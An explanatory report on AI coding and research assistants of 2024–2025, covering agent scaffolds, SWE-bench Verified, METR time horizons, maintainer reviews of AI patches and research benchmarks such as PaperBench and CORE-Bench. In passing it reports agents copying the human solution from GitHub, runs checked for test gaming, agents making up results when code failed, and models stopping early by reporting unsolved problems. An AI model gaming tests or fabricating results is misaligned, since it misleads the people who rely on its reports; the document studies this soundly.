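# AI coding and research assistants in 2024–2025: what they could do, how they failed, and how much they sped up engineers and frontier labs

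## What the coding and research assistants of 2024–2025 were

A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps people write, explain, test or change software. It runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce more of both. AI research assistants use the same models to search and summarise sources, run experiments and draft research. Before 2024, programmers used such tools mostly to get a few lines of code or an answer to a question. By the end of 2025, they could give an agent a whole bug and work on something else until it proposed a fix, which they still had to check and which was often wrong. Much of the work on these tools came from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs also used the tools on their own code, so faster programming might also speed up AI development.

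### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot was an autocomplete tool that read the code and comments around the cursor and suggested what might come next. The programmer could accept the suggestion, change it or keep typing.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) recounts that programmers next took up chatbots, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used them to explain unfamiliar code, look for errors and draft short passages. At first they pasted code back and forth between browser and editor. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, added a chat window with access to the project. The programmer usually still had to copy the suggested code into place and run it.

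Early in 2025 several tools became coding agents. An agent opens and edits multiple files, runs commands and reacts to the results, while the programmer watches, approves changes and stays responsible for what goes into the project. Some agents, such as those in Cursor and Copilot, ran in the code editor. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, ran in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands.

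Agents that worked alone followed within months. OpenAI released a cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025, and GitHub released an agent for Copilot three days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task took 1 to 30 minutes and ran on an isolated copy of the project, at first without internet access. Codex then returned its changes with logs and test results so that users could trace its work. OpenAI told users that they still had to review all of the code themselves before using it. At launch, users could not correct the agent mid-task, and delegating a job took longer than editing interactively. The GitHub agent started when someone assigned it a bug report, as they would to a colleague.

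Product names are a poor guide to these generations. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) groups early Copilot and Cursor with the older assistants that suggest code as people type, but both products later gained agents. Codex and Claude Code could work with a programmer or alone, depending on the job. Study participants who "used Copilot" could therefore have used almost any kind of assistant, and the study's date is often a better indication of which kind than the product's name.

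### One bug, step by step

Much of the testing of coding agents used SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that draws on real bug reports from open-source projects written in the programming language Python. One short report, reprinted by OpenAI, comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It concerns a function that works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The function gave the right answer for two independent straight lines. But when the user combined the two lines into one model and then joined that model to another, the function wrongly reported that each line depended on the other's input. The user wrote "This feels like a bug to me" and included the commands and the faulty output.

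In *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (January 2025), Anthropic walked through a typical run of its own agent on a SWE-bench task. A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold: ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Anthropic's scaffold offered two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The run went like this:

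1. The scaffold sent the model the bug report, which included steps to reproduce the fault, and a brief suggestion of how to proceed.
2. The model asked to see the project's folders and files. The scaffold fetched the listing and put it into the next prompt.
3. The model wrote a small script to trigger the bug, then ran it. The fault appeared, so the model now had a check that it could repeat. (For the astropy bug, a few lines copied from the report would do.)
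4. The model edited the source code by giving an exact piece of existing text and its replacement. The scaffold made such a change only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returned an error message, and the model could try again.
5. The model reran its script to see whether the fault had gone, and went back to editing if it had not.

After 12 steps the model submitted its fix. The benchmark then ran tests the model had never seen, which the project's programmers had written for their own solution, and the fix passed.

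Other runs took more than 100 turns, and some ended only because the model had filled its context window. Anthropic found that the model often submitted solutions it treated as finished but that failed the hidden tests, so an agent's report of success usually shows only that its own check passed. In some cases the model had patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. In others the fix solved the problem but did not match what the original tests expected, which is arguably a fault of the benchmark.

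### How a change reaches users

The loop above ends with a proposed fix, which nobody else can use while it exists on only one computer. Some studies of coding assistants count the results of later steps, such as commits, pull requests or releases, so these terms matter.

A project keeps its code in a repository, where a program such as Git records every change. Someone reports a fault or requests a feature in an issue. To work on it, a developer opens a branch, a separate version of the code that can be changed without disturbing others' work. The developer saves the work in commits, which are bundles of related changes, each with a short description, that the team can reverse later. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project. Other developers review the code and may ask for changes. A maintainer, a person who decides what enters the project,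 then merges it into the main branch or rejects it. Most users may not get the merged code until a release, a packaged version with a number and a list of changes.

Assistants covered different parts of this chain. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete only helped write code. Agents working alongside the developer edited whole files and helped to some extent with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes. Agents working alone produced the commits and pull requests themselves. People still had to decide what to merge and release, so each extra pull request from an agent gave them more to read.

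### Research assistants

Research assistants came in two forms. One searched the web and wrote a report. OpenAI released such a tool, deep research, on 2 February 2025. It took 5 to 30 minutes to search for an answer to a user's question, read web pages and PDFs, and write a report with citations, and it changed direction when it found something unexpected. OpenAI had trained it on tasks that needed a browser and some programming, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

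OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) warned that the tool could invent facts or draw wrong inferences, though it did so less often than earlier ChatGPT models in OpenAI's own tests. It could also mistake rumours for authoritative information, and it often failed to convey how uncertain a finding was. That last fault makes a cited report harder to verify, because readers cannot tell from the tone which claims to check first.

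The other form is a coding agent used for scientific research. It changes the code that trains a model, runs the training, measures the result and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small version of this work, which the company has given to successive Claude models. The agent receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original tests of correctness. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's research ability, because Anthropic fixed both the goal and the score in advance, and a working researcher spends much effort deciding which experiments to run.

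### The main models and tools, by date

Many of the agents that researchers studied ran on Anthropic's Claude models, although OpenAI and Google released competing models throughout 2024 and 2025. The dates below for Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the dates for OpenAI's tools from OpenAI's launch pages, and the date for GitHub's agent from Demirer and colleagues.

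| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | New model under the old name |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Tool that searches the web and writes cited reports |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | Model that could answer at once or reason at length first; coding agent for the terminal |
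| April 2025 | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Coding agent for the terminal |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | Cloud agent that works alone |
| 19 May 2025 | Copilot agent (GitHub) | Cloud agent that starts from an issue |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Models |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Small update to Opus 4 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model for agents and coding |
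| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model for harder engineering and agent work |

The two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet are easy to confuse, but the October version scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable. It scored 49.0%, up from 33.4% for the earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

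Claude Code began as a limited preview. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described a tool that could search a project, edit files, write and run tests, and commit the result. The company reported that in early testing the tool had finished in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quoted testers who found that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5, released eight weeks earlier, were now within reach. These are Anthropic's reports about its own products, but the release dates show that a study that took a year to run and publish described a tool several models out of date.

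Repeating such a study may also be impossible, because Anthropic shut off both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025.

### Why productivity is hard to pin down

By 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted coding assistants or wanted to, according to a survey cited in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026). How much the assistants helped was harder to determine. The review covered 45 papers and reports and found 187 different markers, meaning anything a study uses to represent productivity or something close to it. A study typically used five, so two studies of "productivity" could easily have no measure in common.

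A common measure of time per task is the change in completion time, which is time with AI divided by time without it, minus one. If a fix takes 60 minutes by hand and 45 with an assistant, the change is −25%. That is also a third more fixes per hour, so "25% faster" and "33% more productive" can describe the same experiment. Even for this seemingly simple measure, Wittig and colleagues found that some studies used a clock, some asked people for percentage estimates and some offered a scale of agreement. They concluded that such results can often be compared by direction (faster or slower) but not by size.

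Counting code is easier still, since it can be done automatically from the repository. But an assistant can produce a lot of code that nobody needed, and a good programmer sometimes improves a project by deleting code. Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure that captures quantity over quality. Merged pull requests are better evidence because a reviewer has accepted the work, although a team can raise the count by splitting its work into smaller pieces. The 15 minutes saved on the fix above will also hardly matter to a user if the pull request then waits two days for review.

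Employers and users presumably want value, meaning software that works, reaches people and gets used. Few studies come close to measuring this, and measures taken at different stages of development can differ widely. In the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues, for example, gains were large in code written but much smaller in releases.

Whether the assistants appear to help also depends on how productivity is measured. Among the 167 results that Wittig and colleagues coded from studies explicitly about productivity, 63% were positive and 10% negative. The positive share was 71% for measures of people's perception and 55% for objective measures. The wording of survey questions may explain part of the gap, since disagreeing with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean either no change or a slowdown. The review counted the direction of each result without weighing the size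 of the effect, and some papers contributed several results, so the 63% does not estimate how often assistants help.

The assistants studied in 2024 and 2025 were far weaker than the systems of late 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, could complete tasks that take at least 16 hours. It also reports that Mythos Preview sped up the training code in its test about 52-fold, compared with threefold for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

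## Benchmark tests of coding ability, and how maintainers judged the code

Frontier labs routinely announced new models in 2024 and 2025 with a score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the agent run described earlier. Another widely quoted measure was the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Both measures depend on automatic scoring. METR later showed maintainers some AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work.

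### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each SWE-bench problem starts with a GitHub issue that programmers have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passed both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The patch counts only if it passes every test in both groups.

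This works only if the tests are good, and many in the original 2023 set were not. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests rejected correct fixes, and others could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These problems come from 12 Python projects, and many are small. In a sample that METR examined, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average.

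Scores then rose quickly, from 33.4% for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to a best of 74.9% in August 2025, according to OpenAI. Six months later, the best score had risen only to 80.9%.

A score also depends on the scaffold around the model. METR noticed that Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, tends to report lower scores than developers publish for the same models. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own systems, and it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A gap of a few points between two published scores may therefore come from differences in setup.

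### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, and advised other developers to do the same. It had wanted to know whether progress had slowed because of the models or because of the remaining problems, so it asked at least six engineers to review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

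The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. The tests often required one way of writing the fix. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not name. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. Other tests covered work that the issue did not mention. One problem from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

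OpenAI picked problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 problems are 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%, and models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models did seem to know details that the problems left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This is contamination, meaning that the answer, or strong hints of it, appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over as many as 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some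 fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, recited the problem's description and the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method turned up fewer and milder cases, and Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

It is unclear how far this undermines the scores of 2024 and 2025, because bad tests understate a model's ability while leaked answers overstate it. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks had added, and the models it questioned date from the end of the period. It maintains that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. The climb from 33% to 75% is probably mostly real, since METR's separate measure rose steeply over the same months, but differences of a few points near the top mean much less.

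### Time horizons

A percentage score does not show how hard the solved problems were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR, 2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They get generally the same instructions as the agent and work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times.

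An agent then attempts every task six times. Software scores the runs, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for test gaming. Agents nearly always succeed at very short tasks and nearly always fail at very long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit sets the two other numbers. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^b equals one quarter, which puts the 80% horizon at h divided by 4^(1/b).

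Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in METR's original paper of March 2025. The paper used METR's first task set, Time Horizon 1.0, which had about 170 tasks drawn from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new shorter tasks. Horizons at 80% were roughly five times shorter across the models, which implies about ten minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (A fivefold gap corresponds to a b of about 0.86.) By August 2025 METR put the model's 50% horizon at about an hour, still short of Anthropic's hour and a half. The differences between these figures are within METR's error bars, which have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction.

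A 50-minute horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 50 minutes. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks it completed reliably could use it only for those and get a success rate much higher than 50%.

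It also can't be used to tell which jobs are safe to hand over. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot (METR, 2026). METR cannot measure horizons at a 99% success rate, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no broken ones.

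Time horizons rose quickly during 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures at 50% success, which were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

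METR's estimates also change when it changes its methods. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated horizon for the same GPT-5 model rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while those for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Two months later METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

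The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow.

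However, the same proportional increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose much as METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a far smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

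By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, about 32 times the original figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the tasks differ.

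### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics object that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. A working programmer has to find out what a colleague meant, remember why the code looks the way it does, and satisfy people who may disagree.

METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", and its original paper reported that agents did much worse on messier ones. It argues that a task has to be self-contained to be fair to both the agent and the person METR times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Kwa's note adds that the main purpose was to estimate the trend, and that no single model's horizon matters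 much to that estimate. Even if the 2025 models' horizons were several times shorter on real work, the doubling time would be the same as long as that ratio stayed constant.

Whether it has stayed constant is now in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work with AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that the gap is growing. Naam estimated many of those METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. Other evidence also shows a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

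METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Eighteen issues from working projects

METR's *Research Update* had already compared automatic scores with human review in August 2025. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Both projects were part of METR's earlier randomized trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues alone,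 in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR left out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. The result is close to the roughly 40% that the formula above predicts for a 1.3-hour task, given the model's time horizon (h) of 50 minutes and b of 0.86. So the issues were not unusually hard to solve, at least as measured by tests.

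METR's staff then picked one run per issue at random, reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand, and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so the finding that code could pass the tests and still not be ready to merge is based on only four pull requests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules, even though METR's prompt had told the agent to run any formatting checks. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes, and at least 15, to make each of the four mergeable. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue.

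One of the stdlib-js issues asked for a function that returns part of a string of text. JavaScript's built-in function for this counts in small units of storage, and a single emoji may occupy several. A family emoji, for instance, combines several people and invisible joining characters, so a cut in the wrong place splits the emoji. The new function had to count characters as a reader sees them. Positions are numbered from zero, so given emojis of a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, a request for the text from position 1 up to but not including position 2 should return the pizza.

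The human developer's version steps through the text one visible character at a time and copies those in the requested range. The agent's version first lists every boundary between visible characters, then extracts the text between two of them in one step. Both versions work, and the agent's passed all 26 tests, which covered negative positions, emoji skin tones and text in Hindi and Chinese.

A maintainer would still have sent it back. The agent had written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary input checks. Its tests and documentation were inadequate, and its formatting was wrong. METR estimated that fixing these faults would take 15 minutes. They would not affect someone using the function that day, but they would matter to developers who later had to change it in a library of eight million lines.

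Stdlib-js and hypothesis are large, mature projects with strict standards, and a small company might have accepted the same code. METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls its estimates of repair time very rough.

### What maintainers would have merged

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues from their own projects. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx, and one the testing framework pytest. The patches came from five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing which patches came from an AI.

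The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68%. Their projects had merged all of them years earlier, so on this evidence about a third of good work would be rejected if reviewed again. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way there on average. Reviewers disagree about final details, and the same person may be stricter on some days than on others.

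METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted score would be 50%. The adjustment assumes that this kind of noise leads maintainers to reject AI patches as often as human ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The five models' patches passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, and the maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest.

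METR also converted both kinds of score into time horizons, using estimates of how long each SWE-bench issue would take a person.

| Model | Issues passed on tests, of 95 | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
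| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizons in the last column are uncertain because SWE-bench issues span a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond its data. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some patches that had passed every test did not properly fix the issue or broke other parts of the project. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not properly fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved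 mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many SWE-bench tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code.

Maintainers' scores also seemed to improve about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

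Some of the conditions favoured the agents. For example, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, without feedback, whereas the human patches were final versions that could have been revised after review. A comment such as "use the function we already have" might have been enough to fix many of the patches that failed on quality alone, and METR expects that better prompts would also have helped. The acceptance rates therefore describe first drafts and understate what the agents could have achieved with a reviewer's help. Giving that help takes the reviewer time, which neither the tests nor the acceptance rates measure. METR suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

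## Tests of research work: experiments, replication and cited reports

Research seldom offers a test as clear as running a program to check that a bug is fixed. A researcher has to choose a question, run experiments that could answer it, and judge whether to trust the results. In 2024 and 2025, agents were best at running experiments that someone else had specified, and they improved quickly. They were much worse at judging results, and some made results up when their code failed. Few tests gave them much choice of question. By late 2026, agents could do nearly all the engineering for a research project, but they still gave up on good ideas too early and misjudged what they had found.

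### Why agents led at first and people overtook them

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) sets seven problems in machine-learning engineering, and it also supplied tasks for METR's time-horizon estimates. On most of the problems, a scoring function shows how good the current solution is. Agents did better than human experts when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had longer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) found the same pattern in a different task, and its grades of the work at intervals help to explain the pattern.

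The task was to replicate a published machine-learning paper's results by writing all the code from scratch. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning worked on four papers, with three attempts at each. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to four weeks of part-time work. OpenAI's o1 model worked on the same papers for 36 hours.

o1 was ahead in the early hours, but its score hardly rose after the first. The people passed it after about 24 hours of work. On the three papers with a full human record, they reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

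Starace and colleagues suggest that o1 was good at writing a lot of code quickly but not at working out how to improve it. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper. Speed is enough to win a short contest, but in a longer one an agent also has to see what is wrong with its first version and decide what to try next. Agents also fell behind on RE-Bench, where most tasks gave them a running score, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain this.

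The comparison is not quite even, because the human figure is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. The people could also use ChatGPT and Copilot, so 41.4% is what good researchers achieved with AI tools available.

### Grading a replication

The full benchmark covers 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference of 2024. Agents could browse the web but could not use the authors' own code. A replication is rarely all right or all wrong, so Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper on a rubric that divides it into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 in total. An AI judge marks each of the smallest requirements 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The score S for a larger part of the paper is the weighted average of the scores below it:

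S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the score of one component and each w is its importance. Suppose a paper has two main findings, and the first counts three times as much as the second. An agent that earns half credit for the first and full credit for the second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its output matches the paper. The benchmark reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

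The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main test, 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored under 10%. The rubric gives partial credit, even for code that looks right but never produces a result, so 21% does not mean that Claude replicated one paper in five. In a version of the benchmark that graded only the written code, o1 scored 43.4%. With the same scaffold, it scored 24.4% when the code also had to run and give the right answers.

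All the models except Claude often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that kept the models from stopping early and prompted them to work piece by piece. With this scaffold, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so which of the two scored higher depended on the scaffold.

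### Rerunning published code

It is easier to rerun code that a paper's authors have already released. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested this with 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks:

- At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
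- At the middle level, it receives instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe that rebuilds the software environment the code needs.
- At the hardest level, it receives the code and a README file with instructions. It has to install the right libraries, work out which command to run, and find the results.

An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about a paper correctly. A question might ask for a model's test accuracy or for a value that appears only in a plot. In September 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, passed 60% of the easiest tasks and 21% of the hardest.

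In December 2025 the benchmark's team declared the hardest level solved. Their post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, shows that the result depended on the scaffold and the grading as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, which rose to 95% after the team corrected its grading. The grader had rejected some right answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the agent used a different but valid method. One task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The team had barely noticed such faults when the best agents scored about 20%.

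The scaffold affected models differently. Claude Opus 4.1 did better in the team's scaffold (51%) than in Claude Code (42%). On the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, GPT-5's best score was 27%, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38%, although GPT-5 came out six months later and did better on METR's tasks and on SWE-bench. Such scores may depend more on how well the scaffold suited the model than on how well the model could have rerun the code, and they probably understate what 2025 models could do in a suitable scaffold.

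The benchmark also leaves out the worst cases. All 90 papers came from a site whose code was already known to run, and Siegel and colleagues kept only those whose code finished in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection and notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers could completely reproduce only 18 of 28 machine learning papers that came with data and code.

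Even a perfect score on CORE-Bench would show only that an agent can run a paper's code and read the output. The benchmark does not test whether the researchers reported their results correctly or ran a sensible experiment.

### Experiments with a fixed score

Agents have improved most at tasks where a computer can score each attempt. An extreme case is a test in which Anthropic has each new model speed up training code. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

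The jump from 3 to 52 shows that Claude became very good at this kind of work, but not that it became 17 times better at research. Successive speed-ups multiply, so four changes that each make the code 2.7 times faster will together make it about 53 times faster. The result also depends on how slow the code was to begin with.

Anthropic reported a broader experiment in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared findings with each other. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

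share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 combined hours and $18,000 of computing.

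The agents designed every experiment, which is more than the optimisation test requires, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method scored highly on a small version of the problem but did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models, so a high score did not necessarily mean the company could use the finding.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar limit when it ran newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task that required them to improve a score. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques used in the best runs all resembled published ones.

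### Results that no experiment produced

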